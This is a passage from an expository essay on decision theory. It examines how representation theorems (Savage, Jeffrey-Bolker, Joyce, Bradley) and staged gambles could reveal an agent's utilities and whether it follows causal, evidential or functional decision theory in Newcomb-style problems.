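| Money is worth twice as much in health | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

In each row, probability times utility is the same for illness as for health, so both rows predict indifference. They also agree about every other bet on her health, because only the products matter. In general, let u(x, s) be the utility of outcome x in state s, so that the value of an act f is

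Σ P(s) · u(f(s), s).

An observer can replace P with any other probability function Q that gives a positive probability to the same states, provided the utilities change to v(x, s) = u(x, s) · P(s)/Q(s). Every act then keeps the same value, because Q(s) · v(x, s) = P(s) · u(x, s). The observer can therefore assign the agent almost any beliefs and adjust the utilities to compensate, and cannot learn from further bets which assignment is right.

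The woman in the second row still satisfies Savage's axioms, since she prefers more money to less in both states and ranks bets consistently. The theorem assigns her a probability of 1/2 for illness because it allows only utilities that do not vary with the state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are arguably such agents. To learn what the woman believes, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as her own estimate of how likely she is to fall ill.

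This freedom does not help to explain one-boxing with CDT. Even if a CDT agent values money differently depending on whether the closed box is full, it still takes both boxes for every p, as long as it would like an extra $1,000 in each state.

### Jeffrey's ranking of propositions

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, suits an EDT agent. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, so the utility of the swim is an average:

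U(swim) = P(cramp | swim) · U(swim and cramp) + P(no cramp | swim) · U(swim and no cramp).

EDT uses this formula to evaluate acts, and Jeffrey applies it to every proposition. The proposition that the swimmer gets cramp divides into the case where she drowns and the case where she doesn't, and Bolker assumes that the agent can keep dividing any proposition in this way. So the utility of every outcome depends on what the agent believes.

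The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must also satisfy the averaging and impartiality axioms. Averaging says that if A is better than B and they cannot both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them. Impartiality lets the observer compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better than both, and no two of the three can be true together. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because C carries the same weight in each. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever third proposition the observer uses, as long as it is not exactly as good as A and B. Broome concedes that the axiom only makes sense to someone who already has expected utility in mind, but he thinks Savage's axiom about bets has the same defect.

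This ranking determines less than Savage's does. Let T be a proposition that is bound to be true. Its utility is the agent's expectation of how things will go, or the status quo. If P and U represent the ranking, so do

P' = P(cU + d) and U' = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

provided that the four constants meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, so that the order stays the same;
- cU(T) + d = 1, so that the probabilities still add up to 1;
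- cU(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X in the ranking, so that every probability is positive.

Bolker proved that two probability-utility pairs, (P, U) and (P', U'), represent the same preferences only if a fractional linear transformation takes U to U'. The transformation works because P and P · U are both additive over mutually exclusive propositions. Any weighted sum of the two is additive too, so the new utility of "A or B" is still the average of the new utilities of A and B, weighted by their new probabilities.

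Suppose P(A) = 0.5, U(A) = 1 and U(not-A) = −1, so that the status quo has utility 0. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| Proposition | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Status quo (T) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not-A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both representations give the same preference order, but an observer who uses P and U will conclude that the agent thinks A and not-A equally likely, while one who uses P' and U' will conclude that it thinks A three times as likely as not-A. They will also disagree about its values, because the gain in utility from the status quo to A and the loss from the status quo to not-A are in the ratio 1:1 under U and 1:3 under U'. An affine transformation of U would have preserved this ratio.

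The third condition applies to every proposition in the ranking, not only to A and not-A. Some ways for A to be false may be much worse than others, and if any of them has a utility of −2 or less, the transformation in the table is not allowed. But every way for A to be true might instead be equally good, and every way for it to be false equally bad. Then, with a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1, c can take any value between −1 and 1, so P'(A) = 0.5(1 + c) can be anything between 0 and 1. An observer could infer from the ranking that the agent wants A to be true, but nothing about how likely the agent thinks A is.

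When c = 0, the second condition makes d equal to 1, and the transformation reduces to U' = aU + b with the probabilities unchanged. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound, c must be 0, because any other c would make cU + d negative for propositions that were good enough or bad enough. But Broome notes that nobody has explained clearly what preferences must be like for utility to be unbounded in both directions. A ranking with no best and no worst proposition isn't enough, and he finds Jeffrey's own condition intuitively opaque. An observer with a finite record of comparisons can't establish that utility is unbounded.

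A single known probability would also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the observer learns that the agent does give A a probability of 0.5, and that A is better than the status quo. Then cU(A) + d must be 1. Since cU(T) + d is also 1, and U(A) and U(T) differ, c must be zero.

### Outcomes, news and choices

Samet and Schmeidler combine Jeffrey's ranking with a finite set of outcomes like Savage's. In one of their examples, an academic has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only about whether the journal rejects it, asks for a revision or accepts it. Two sets of numbers they give for a three-outcome case show how far two observers could differ about her.

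| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observer: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First observer: utility | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second observer: probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second observer: utility | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

Both observers predict the same ranking of every piece of news she might hear. For example, both predict that she would be indifferent between learning that the journal wants a revision and learning that it has made a final decision, to accept or reject. The first observer assigns 1/2 to both pieces of news, and the second assigns 3/4 to both, since the final decision is worth (1/2)/(1/6 + 1/2) = 3/4. Samet and Schmeidler describe this as a balance between optimism and contentment. The second observer thinks she is more hopeful of acceptance but would be nearly as happy with a revision.

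A lottery with a stated chance would distinguish between them, provided she believed the chance. Suppose she could choose between a certain revision and a lottery with a 60% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of rejection. The lottery has a utility of 0.6 on both scales, so the first observer predicts that she will take the lottery and the second predicts that she will take the revision.

Their model lets an observer work out the outcomes from the ranking instead of guessing them. An event counts as an outcome if no further information would make it more or less desirable, and no larger event has this property. "The paper needs a revision" is an outcome because the academic doesn't care which editor handled it, but "Alice is the editor" is not, because the academic would still want to know what Alice decided.

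This test could distinguish two explanations of one-boxing. An agent that gets satisfaction from taking only one box would rather learn that it won $1,000,000 by one-boxing than that it won the same sum another way. An EDT agent that cares only about money would be indifferent. But the test compares two pieces of news, and the agent may never have to choose between them.

An agent's choices do not reveal most of the preferences in Jeffrey's ranking. An observer can see an agent choose between "I take one box" and "I take both", but not between having Alice or Bob as its editor when that isn't up to the agent. Samet and Schmeidler suggest that a preference of the second kind shows what the agent would choose if it could, and they accept that the observer must rely on the agent's reports. They hope that brain imaging and cheaper measures such as eye tracking can help check those reports.

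Even when the agent can choose, its choices may not match its ranking of news. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike and can each act nice or nasty. A twin who follows CDT will act nasty. But if she learned that she was going to act nice, she would have reason to be pleased, because her twin would probably do the same. Broome calls the preference that guides her choice "decisional" and the preference about what to learn "valuational". He thinks Jeffrey's theory is probably wrong about the first and right about the second.

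Only an EDT agent is certain to choose between acts according to its ranking of news. An observer who assumes that a CDT agent's choices also follow its ranking of news will infer the wrong utilities. Asking the agent what news it would like to hear avoids this mistake, since a CDT agent and an EDT agent with the same beliefs and values should give the same answers. But the observer then relies on what the agent says, which revealed preference was supposed to make unnecessary.

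### Joyce's theorem for both CDT and EDT

Joyce asks for two rankings under suppositions, one of beliefs and one of preferences. For example, the agent judges whether a full box is more likely supposing that it one-boxes than supposing that it two-boxes, and whether it would like a full box more under one supposition than the other.

The preference ranking and the belief ranking must both be complete and transitive. Under any one supposition, the agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability and its preferences must obey the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Supposing something may change how likely the agent thinks the possible outcomes are, but not how much it wants a fully specified outcome. Finally, wherever the agent's preferences imply that one proposition is more probable than another, the belief ranking must not contradict them. From these axioms and some technical conditions, Joyce proves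 that the probabilities are unique and that the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

The belief ranking removes the freedom that Jeffrey's theory leaves. In the earlier example, P gives A a probability of 0.5 and P' gives it 0.75. If the agent ranks A and not-A as equally likely, the observer can rule out P'. Bolker assumes that the agent can always divide propositions further, so the observer can compare any proposition with combinations of equally likely ones and measure its probability as finely as necessary.

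Recovering the utilities takes one more step, because each supposition initially has its own scale. Joyce joins two scales by finding two points at which they match, much as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have utilities of 10 and 4 on the scale for one supposition, and Y₁ and Y₂ have utilities of 3 and 1 on the scale for another. If the agent finds X₁ under the first supposition exactly as desirable as Y₁ under the second, and likewise X₂ and Y₂, the observer can convert the second scale to the first by multiplying by (10 − 4)/(3 − 1) = 3 and then adding 1.

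Nothing so far depends on what kind of supposition the agent makes. To get EDT, Joyce adds a condition that makes the probabilities ordinary conditional probabilities. To get CDT, he adds conditions that make them reflect the agent's beliefs about what its acts would cause. He concludes that the two theories agree about what value is and disagree only about which beliefs an agent should use to evaluate its acts. His version of EDT also covers an agent that is certain it will two-box, because his conditional probabilities can be defined even when the condition has probability zero.

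Given all of this information, the observer could read the decision rule off the agent's beliefs.

| Rule | Does a full box become more likely on supposing one-boxing? | Does the lesion become more likely on supposing smoking? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| EDT | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | No |

The difficulty is making sure the agent answers using the same kind of supposition it uses to decide. A committed two-boxer can agree that if it turns out to have taken one box, the closed box is probably full, but it doesn't think this matters to its decision.

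Joyce would not mind that his belief ranking isn't a record of choices. He thinks theorists should not try to reduce rational belief to rational desire, partly because doing so forces them to make unreasonable demands on preferences. For example, he criticizes Brad Armendt's theorem for CDT, which relies on work by Peter Fishburn. Fishburn's axioms imply that some act could make an agent indifferent between an asteroid that destroys all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce does not think there is any such act.

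### Does the theorem cover FDT?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT uses Joyce's representation theorem. The theorem allows the agent to suppose propositions other than its acts, so it can suppose "my decision procedure yields one-boxing". Joyce's definition imposes three conditions. The probabilities under a supposition C must obey the usual laws, C must have probability 1, and any proposition X must be at least as probable under C as "X and C" was before the supposition.

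An intervention of the kind FDT uses can meet all three conditions, provided the agent has a graph that its probabilities fit. After an intervention, the usual laws of probability still hold, and the output that the agent has set is certain. The third condition holds because, when the agent sets the output of its procedure to C, it removes from its calculation the probability of C given whatever C depends on. That factor is at most 1, so removing it cannot make any possibility that includes C less probable.

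But what a procedure yields from a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's procedure yields one-boxing, then "it yields two-boxing" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". If the agent recognised that statement as a contradiction, the usual laws of probability would require it to give the statement probability 0 under every supposition, but also probability 1 when supposing it true, and no function can do both. The FDT agent must therefore treat all the outputs it considers as open possibilities, even though at most one of them is logically possible.

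An FDT agent must also have a view about which other mathematical facts would change with the output. The graph is meant to contain this information, but Joyce's theorem doesn't help construct the graph, because it takes the agent's beliefs under each supposition as given. So the theorem fits an FDT agent that already has a suitable graph, but this is not much support for FDT in particular, since Joyce thinks any reasonable decision theory should be expressible in the same form.

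### Bradley's conditional prospects

An observer can recover unique probabilities without a separate ranking of beliefs if the agent also ranks conditionals. In Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), the agent ranks plain propositions and conditional ones, such as "if it rains tomorrow, we will cancel the trip to the seaside". The ranking must be complete and transitive, and any proposition must rank between the better and worse ways it could come true. The agent must also prefer "if f, then x" to "if f, then y" exactly when it prefers "f and x" to "f and y". Bradley also needs some propositions to which the agent is suitably neutral, an idea he takes from Ramsey. Given these and some technical conditions, the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once the observer chooses a scale.

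Bradley sets the utility of the status quo at 0 and proves that

V(if f, then h) = P(f) · [V(f and h) − V(f)].

A conditional matters to the agent only if its first part is true, so the observer can infer the probability of the first part from how much the agent cares about the conditional. Suppose that rain at a picnic has utility −2 and rain with a tent has utility 1, so the tent raises the utility of rain by 3. If the conditional "if it rains, there will be a tent" has utility 0.9, the agent's probability of rain is 0.9/3 = 0.3. This method allows an outcome to be worth more in one state than in another, because it uses the value of having a tent when it rains.

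Bradley argues that Savage's theory and Jeffrey's apply to different parts of this larger ranking and so are not rivals. In Newcomb's problem, the conditional prospect "if the closed box is full, I get $1,000,000, and if it is empty, I get nothing" has the value that CDT gives to one-boxing, 1,000,000p. The proposition "I take only the closed box" has the value that EDT gives it, 1,000,000q. Both values come from the same probabilities and utilities. An observer with the whole ranking could work out the agent's utilities first and then see which kind of prospect its choices follow. A CDT agent's choices would follow the conditionals, and an EDT agent's would follow the propositions. An FDT agent's choices would follow the propositions in Newcomb's problem and the conditionals in the smoking lesion problem.

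Bradley's theorem also assumes that there are mitigating circumstances that can offset the difference between any two prospects. This strong assumption resembles the one Joyce objects to in Fishburn, but Bradley says that it only makes his result easier to prove. He also holds that the probability of "if f, then h" is the probability of h given f. David Lewis and others proved that this leads to absurd results if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, so Bradley gives conditionals a different logic.

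Bradley and Joyce disagree about what an agent can prefer. Joyce's agent compares a proposition under one supposition with a proposition under another. Bradley doubts that such comparisons are preferences. In his own theory, the agent judges everything from its present beliefs, which he likens to standing in one place and judging how high two hills would look from two other places. Joyce's comparisons seem to him to require setting a view from one place against a view from another.

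An observer could not collect Bradley's ranking by watching choices either. He says that it "seems doubtful" to interpret it as revealed preference, because choices reflect attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. (Daley and Sadowski's theorem and Salonia's start from how people play games instead.)

### Being representable as a maximiser

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if an observer obtained a complete ranking that satisfied one of these sets of axioms, the resulting utility function need not describe anything in the agent's mind. A bank's cash machine can be represented as a human teller who never tires without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the actions that keep her safe. The theorem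 assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer match his desires.

Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), makes a related point about probabilities. Preferences that fit the expected utility model also fit models in which the agent's degrees of belief do not obey the laws of probability. For example, the agent's degree of belief in each state could be the square of that state's original probability, so that it believes to degree 0.25 that a fair coin will land heads and to degree 0.25 that it will land tails. If the agent weights the utility in each state by the square root of its degree of belief in that state, it will rank every act exactly as an expected utility maximizer with the original probabilities would. In the terms used earlier, the observer has changed both P and D, and the changes cancel out.

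Meacham and Weisberg reject the reply that people maximise expected utility, or come close enough. They cite evidence that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. A special pleasure in good bargains could explain these choices, but if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial, which was Samuelson's complaint about the economics of his day. Meacham and Weisberg answer the claim that people come close enough by arguing that other models, such as Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, predict choices better at the same level of abstraction. They acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour.

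A more cautious reply is only about agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, whether or not any people are like that. Meacham and Weisberg object that there is no evidence about how such agents would think. The agents might reach the same preferences by a rule that does not involve numbers, or their utilities might depend on the state.

The remaining option is to define an agent's utilities as whatever the theorem assigns to it. Binmore and other behaviourists might be content with this, since they do not claim to describe mental causes. But people who violate the axioms would then have no utilities, and anyone with utilities would maximise expected utility by definition. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that these utilities are not the ones people mean when they explain what someone wants or advise them on what to do. They would rather treat belief and desire as ordinary psychological notions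 and leave it to empirical research to make them precise. That research could draw on more than preferences, because beliefs also affect emotions and memory, and because people do not always act on their beliefs. Someone may know that cockroaches are harmless and still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

How much this matters to an observer depends on what the utilities are for. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper that builds on Zynda's example, examines when two representations describe different minds and when they differ only in notation. The squared probabilities may only be different notation, as long as everyone knows to take the square root, but the two accounts of the academic and her paper differ in substance. Suppose a friend who knows the editors can either guarantee her a revision or send the paper somewhere with a 60% chance of acceptance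 and a 40% chance of rejection, and wants to choose using the academic's own utilities. Her ranking of news is the same under both accounts, but the friend should take the risk if a revision is worth 1/2 to her and arrange the revision if it is worth 3/4.

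## Measuring utility first and the decision rule second

With Joyce's and Bradley's theorems, an observer could infer an agent's utilities and decision rule together, but only from rankings that nobody could collect by watching choices. An observer relying on choices can instead work in two stages. First, the observer measures utility using only gambles on which CDT, EDT and FDT agree. Then the observer looks at choices on which the theories disagree, such as Newcomb's problem, and works out which decision rule, given those utilities, would lead to the agent's choices.

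### Gambles on which the theories agree

CDT, EDT and FDT calculate expected utility with different kinds of probability, but these are equal under act-state independence. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn decides a bet. Learning that the agent bet on red doesn't make a red ball more likely, and neither would making the agent bet on red or making every copy of its decision procedure bet on red. The observer can therefore interpret the bet without knowing which theory the agent follows.

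The holiday lottery worked like this, but the agent had to believe the stated chances. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, found a method that doesn't need stated chances. It starts from a proposition that the agent doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. Ramsey calls a proposition "ethically neutral" if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good to the agent. The term has nothing to do with morality. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, points out that no proposition is neutral in every respect, because someone who has bet on the number of stars cares whether it is even. The proposition only has to be neutral apart from such bets.

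The observer next needs a neutral proposition, N, that the agent thinks is as likely to be true as false. To find one, offer the agent a choice between $1,000,000 if N is true and nothing otherwise, and $1,000,000 if N is false and nothing otherwise. If the agent's credence in N is x, the first bet is worth

x · u(1,000,000) + (1 − x) · u(0),

and the second is worth the same with x and 1 − x swapped. An agent that would rather have the million than nothing is indifferent only if x is 1/2.

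The observer now sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1,000,000 at 1. The sum that the agent finds exactly as good as either bet has utility 0.5. Gambles on N between that sum and each end of the scale give the sums with utilities 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. To measure utility above $1,000,000, the observer looks for a larger sum that makes the agent indifferent between two gambles. One pays the larger sum if N is true and nothing if it is false. The other pays $1,000,000 if N is true and the sum with utility 0.5 if it is false. The larger sum then has utility 1.5.

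| Utility | Sum, if utility is linear in money | Sum, if utility is the square root of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $562,500 |
| 1.5 | $1,500,000 | $2,250,000 |

With this scale, the observer can also measure the agent's credence in other propositions. If the square-root agent values a guaranteed $250,000 as much as a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, its credence in rain is 0.5.

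To measure belief, Ramsey advised keeping bets for money small, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more money, although he noted that people can't be bothered with trifles. An observer preparing for Newcomb's problem needs to know the shape of the utility function between $0 and almost $2,000,000, which small bets would not show.

### When taking a bet is evidence

Ramsey also worried that proposing a bet might change the agent's opinions, much as bringing a charge into an electric field changes the field. Richard Jeffrey applied this worry to Ramsey's own method. Some of Ramsey's gambles are as causally impossible as Broome's bet on the weather, so the observer could make the offer convincing only by changing the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Bradley suggests instead asking the agent which possibility she would prefer to be true, which relies on her introspection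 as well as her choices.

Gambles for money avoid most of this difficulty. If being offered a bet on N changes the agent's credence in N by the same amount whichever option the agent takes, the observer can just measure the new credence.

A worse problem arises if taking a bet is evidence about N. Ramsey's method, as Bradley reconstructs it, uses a single credence in N to evaluate both bets. An EDT agent uses its credence given that it takes each bet, and the two may differ. Suppose a friendly predictor has forecast which side the agent will take and has arranged for that side to win 60% of the time. An EDT agent with linear utility values both bets at $600,000 and is indifferent between them, so the observer wrongly concludes that its credence in N is 1/2 whichever bet it takes. The agent is also indifferent between either bet and a certain $600,000, so the observer assigns $600,000 a utility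 of 0.5, and the agent seems to value each extra dollar more than the last. If the predictor were hostile and the agent's side won only 40% of the time, the agent would seem to value each extra dollar less than the last.

A CDT agent with the same utilities that thinks N has a 50% chance whichever bet it takes would be indifferent at $500,000. Stage one would then assign different utility functions to two agents that value money identically.

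The observer can catch this error by checking whether the scale is consistent. With the friendly predictor, the EDT agent's next two answers are $360,000 (for utility 0.25) and $840,000 (for 0.75). A gamble on N between those two sums should be worth as much to the agent as the sum with utility 0.5, which is $600,000. But the agent values it at 0.6 × $840,000 + 0.4 × $360,000 = $648,000. Ramsey's axioms rule out answers like these. The check doesn't reveal the cause, because an agent that was merely optimistic about its luck could give the same answers.

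### Which problems separate which theories

For stage two, the observer needs to know where the theories disagree. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares them using causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the act, the forecast and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the mechanism behind each of these. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's policy, a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Arrows run from the policy to the act and, through the predictor's method, to the forecast. The act and the forecast determine the payoff.

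The theories then differ in which variable they use and what they do with it:

- EDT computes E[U | act, observations]. Learning the act tells the agent about its policy, which tells it about the forecast.
- CDT computes E[U | do(act), observations]. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the policy to the act, so the act no longer carries any information about the forecast.
- FDT computes E[U | do(policy)]. Setting the policy changes both the act and the forecast.

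In a stage-one gamble, the policy is connected to the payoff only through the act, so the three calculations agree.

On this account, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It is "updateless", meaning it evaluates policies without considering what the agent has observed, and it counts logical dependence as a kind of causation. MacDermott and colleagues treat these as separate features and get six theories. They apply the theories to Newcomb's problem, transparent Newcomb, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same source code. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the $1,000,000 if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing it there.

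| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, second box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT that takes account of observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |

Newcomb's problem distinguishes only CDT from the other theories. In the transparent version, an EDT agent takes both boxes because it can already see the million, so its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there. The twin problem distinguishes updateless CDT, because changing one's own policy does not physically change the twin's.

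Even with all three problems, the observer can sort the six theories into only four groups. EDT behaves like the version of FDT that takes account of observations, and updateless EDT behaves like FDT. The smoking lesion problem might separate updateless EDT from FDT, but MacDermott and colleagues note that philosophers question whether that problem is well defined. They separate EDT from the version of FDT that takes account of observations with a problem called XOR blackmail. An accurate predictor sends a letter asking for money only if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though paying has no effect on whether it does.

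Transparent Newcomb is also hard to run. When the second box is empty, all six theories recommend taking the $1,000, so only trials with a full box can distinguish between them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent will see a full box in only one trial in a hundred. If half the agents in an experiment follow EDT and half follow FDT, about 99% of those that see a full box will follow FDT, and an observer who counts only those trials will think that almost all the agents in the experiment follow FDT.

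Asking the agents to commit in advance would avoid this problem but change their choices. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a binding commitment to one-box on seeing a full box raises the expected winnings of an EDT or CDT agent from $11,000 to about $990,000, so both would commit if they could do so before the forecast. If they had to commit after the forecast but before looking into the box, the CDT agent would not commit to one-boxing, but the EDT agent still would, because its commitment would be evidence that the box was full.

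### A rule that mixes EDT and CDT

An agent might give some weight to each theory. The following model is only an illustration of what stage two could measure. Let the closed box hold M dollars or nothing, let the open box hold K dollars, and let utility be linear. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by (2q − 1)M − K, where q is the predictor's accuracy. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is worse by K. An agent that gives weight w to EDT and 1 − w to CDT values the difference at

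w[(2q − 1)M − K] + (1 − w)(−K) = w(2q − 1)M − K.

It one-boxes while this is positive, and switches to two-boxing when K reaches

K* = w(2q − 1)M.

The observer can find K* by raising the amount in the open box until the agent takes it.

Robert Nozick proposed a rule of this kind in *Decision-Value*, a chapter of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He multiplied an act's causal expected utility by one weight and its evidential expected utility by another, and called the sum the act's decision value. He meant the weights to reflect how much force each principle deserves, not how likely it is to be correct. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, agree with him that it would be unreasonable to have absolute confidence in either principle. They say that someone with absolute confidence in the reasoning for two-boxing would take both boxes even if the open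 box held only $1, and that someone with absolute confidence in evidential expected utility would leave the open box even if it held almost $1,000,000. The second claim is too strong for their own example, in which the predictor is right 90% of the time, because an EDT agent with linear utility would take both boxes if the open box held more than $800,000.

A weighted agent also behaves differently from one that tosses a coin before each choice to decide which theory to follow. With q = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the weighted agent one-boxes whenever the open box holds less than $400,000, while the coin-tosser one-boxes half the time at every amount up to $800,000. In a group made up equally of EDT and CDT agents, half the choices are also one-boxing at those amounts, so the observer has to find each agent's switching point separately.

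### What else could explain the switching point

Suppose M is $1,000,000 and the agent switches at $400,000. It may give EDT half the weight and believe that the predictor is right 90% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Or it may follow EDT completely and believe that the predictor is right 70% of the time, since 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Changing M doesn't distinguish these cases, because K* changes in proportion. Similarly, an agent that always takes both boxes could follow CDT, or it could follow EDT and believe that the predictor is guessing. The observer therefore can't identify the decision rule without knowing what the agent believes about q. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents the agent's decision theory and its subjective model of the world as separate variables.

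The observer could tell the agent how accurate the predictor is, but "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the point that 90% of one-boxing forecasts can be right without 90% of one-boxers finding a full box. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 100 players out of 1,000 and two-boxing for the other 900, and 90% of each group do as forecast. Then 180 players one-box (90 from each group), and only half of them find the million. Of the 820 who two-box, 10 find it. An EDT agent with linear utility who knew these figures would switch to two-boxing when the transparent box held about $488,000. An observer who took q to be 0.9 for both acts would then calculate w as 0.61 instead of 1.

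The observer can instead measure the agent's belief, using the utilities from stage one. A bet on whether the predictor was right about another player has act-state independence, but the agent may think that it is harder to predict than other people. Ramsey's conditional bets, which are called off unless some condition holds, come closer to what the observer needs. The agent could be offered a bet that the closed box is full, which counts only if the agent one-boxes. The odds it accepts show its credence that the box is full, given that it one-boxes. A second bet, which counts only if it two-boxes, shows its credence given that it two-boxes. The stakes must be small, or the bets will influence whether the agent one-boxes. The method also fails for an agent that is certain it will two-box, because it doesn't care about the odds on the first bet, which it expects to be called off.

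Agents may also doubt the story about the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright think that many one-boxers do not quite believe that their choice can't affect what is in the closed box, and that with a million dollars at stake this is reasonable. They imagine the box on a distant stage, with somebody thumping around underneath and a predictor who also works as a magician. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability c to the hypothesis that its choice affects the contents, so that one-boxing would leave the box full with probability q and two-boxing with probability 1 − q. It then switches to two-boxing at

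K* = c(2q − 1)M.

This is the earlier formula with c in place of w. When q is 0.9 and the open box holds the usual $1,000, a CDT agent will one-box if it thinks the chance of a trick is more than 1 in 800. So even an observer who knows the agent's belief about q and varies the accuracy can't tell whether the agent gives weight to EDT or suspects a trick.

A change in the set-up could distinguish them. Schmidtz and Wright imagine a player walking out of the door with the closed box under her arm when somebody offers her $1,000. They think she should uncontroversially take it. But if she follows EDT, hasn't looked inside, and knows that the predictor forecast her response to this offer, taking the money is still bad news about the box. The observer could run stage two with the box already in the agent's hands. If K* fell to zero, the agent had probably suspected a trick, but suspicion would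 be a poor explanation if K* stayed at $400,000.

### Why utility has to come first

The formula for K* assumes linear utility. Suppose an agent follows EDT completely, believes that q is 0.9, and has a utility equal to the square root of its winnings. It switches when

0.9 · √1,000,000 = 0.1 · √(1,000,000 + K) + 0.9 · √K,

which gives a K of about $729,000. An observer who assumes linear utility divides this by $800,000 and gets w = 0.91. The agent seems to give CDT some weight, but it gives CDT none.

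If the observer repeats the experiment with q = 0.7, the same agent switches at about $268,000, and the calculation gives w = 0.67. A weight that changes with the predictor's accuracy would be a sign that something was wrong with the model, but a wrong model does not always produce such a change. An EDT agent whose utility is the square of its winnings switches at exactly (2q − 1)M for every q above 0.5, just as an agent with linear utility does, so no amount of data on switching points would distinguish them. Stage one distinguishes them easily, because the sum with utility 0.5 is about $707,000 for the agent with squared utility and $500,000 for the agent with linear utility.

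When utility is curved, the agent's overall credence that the closed box is full also matters. In the linear model, the extra K dollars are worth the same whether the closed box is full or empty, so the CDT part of the calculation doesn't depend on this credence. With square-root utility, the extra money is worth more if the closed box is empty. Suppose an agent with square-root utility gives each theory half the weight and believes that q is 0.9. Its credence in a full box could be anywhere from 0.1, if it is sure that it will two-box, to 0.9, if it is sure that it will one-box. K* is about $189,000 in the first case and about $387,000 in the second. Even with the right utility function and the right q, the observer can't calculate w without knowing what the agent expects itself to do.

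### Do the utilities carry over?

The two-stage procedure assumes that a sum of money is worth as much to the agent in Newcomb's problem as it was in the gambles on N. Winnings from stage one can make this false. If the square-root agent wins $1,000,000 in stage one and keeps it, further money is worth less to it, and its utility function over the sums in stage two is closer to linear. It then switches at about $794,000. An observer who used the utilities from stage one would expect even a pure EDT agent to switch at $729,000, so no weight between 0 and 1 would fit. Experimenters can avoid this by paying for only one choice, chosen at random at the end.

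The predictor must not see the answers from stage one either. Even a CDT agent would have a reason to give answers that made it look like a one-boxer if it knew the predictor would base its forecast on them. Its answers would then affect more than the gamble in front of it, and the observer could no longer infer its utilities from them.

An outcome can also be worth more in one situation than in another, as the $100 was in the example about illness. In Newcomb's problem, $1,000 may be worth less to someone who has just missed a million. The observer can allow for this by using the same prizes in stage one, for instance in a gamble that pays $1,000,000 if N is true and $1,000 if it is false. The measured utility of the smaller prize will then include any disappointment that comes with it. But a gamble on N can't reproduce the experience of having one's choice predicted.

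The hardest case is an agent that cares about what its act stands for. In his Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), Nozick suggests that an act takes on some of the value of what it symbolises, so someone may wash her hands because doing so stands for being free of guilt. One sign of a symbolic motive is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim for it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing might stand for not being greedy. Stage one involves no boxes, so it would not detect this motive.

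If the symbolic value of one-boxing is worth a fixed b dollars to an agent with linear utility, the switching point becomes

K* = w(2q − 1)M + b.

With a predictor that tosses a coin (q = 0.5), K* equals b. The observer could subtract b from K* at other values of q and calculate w from the remainder.

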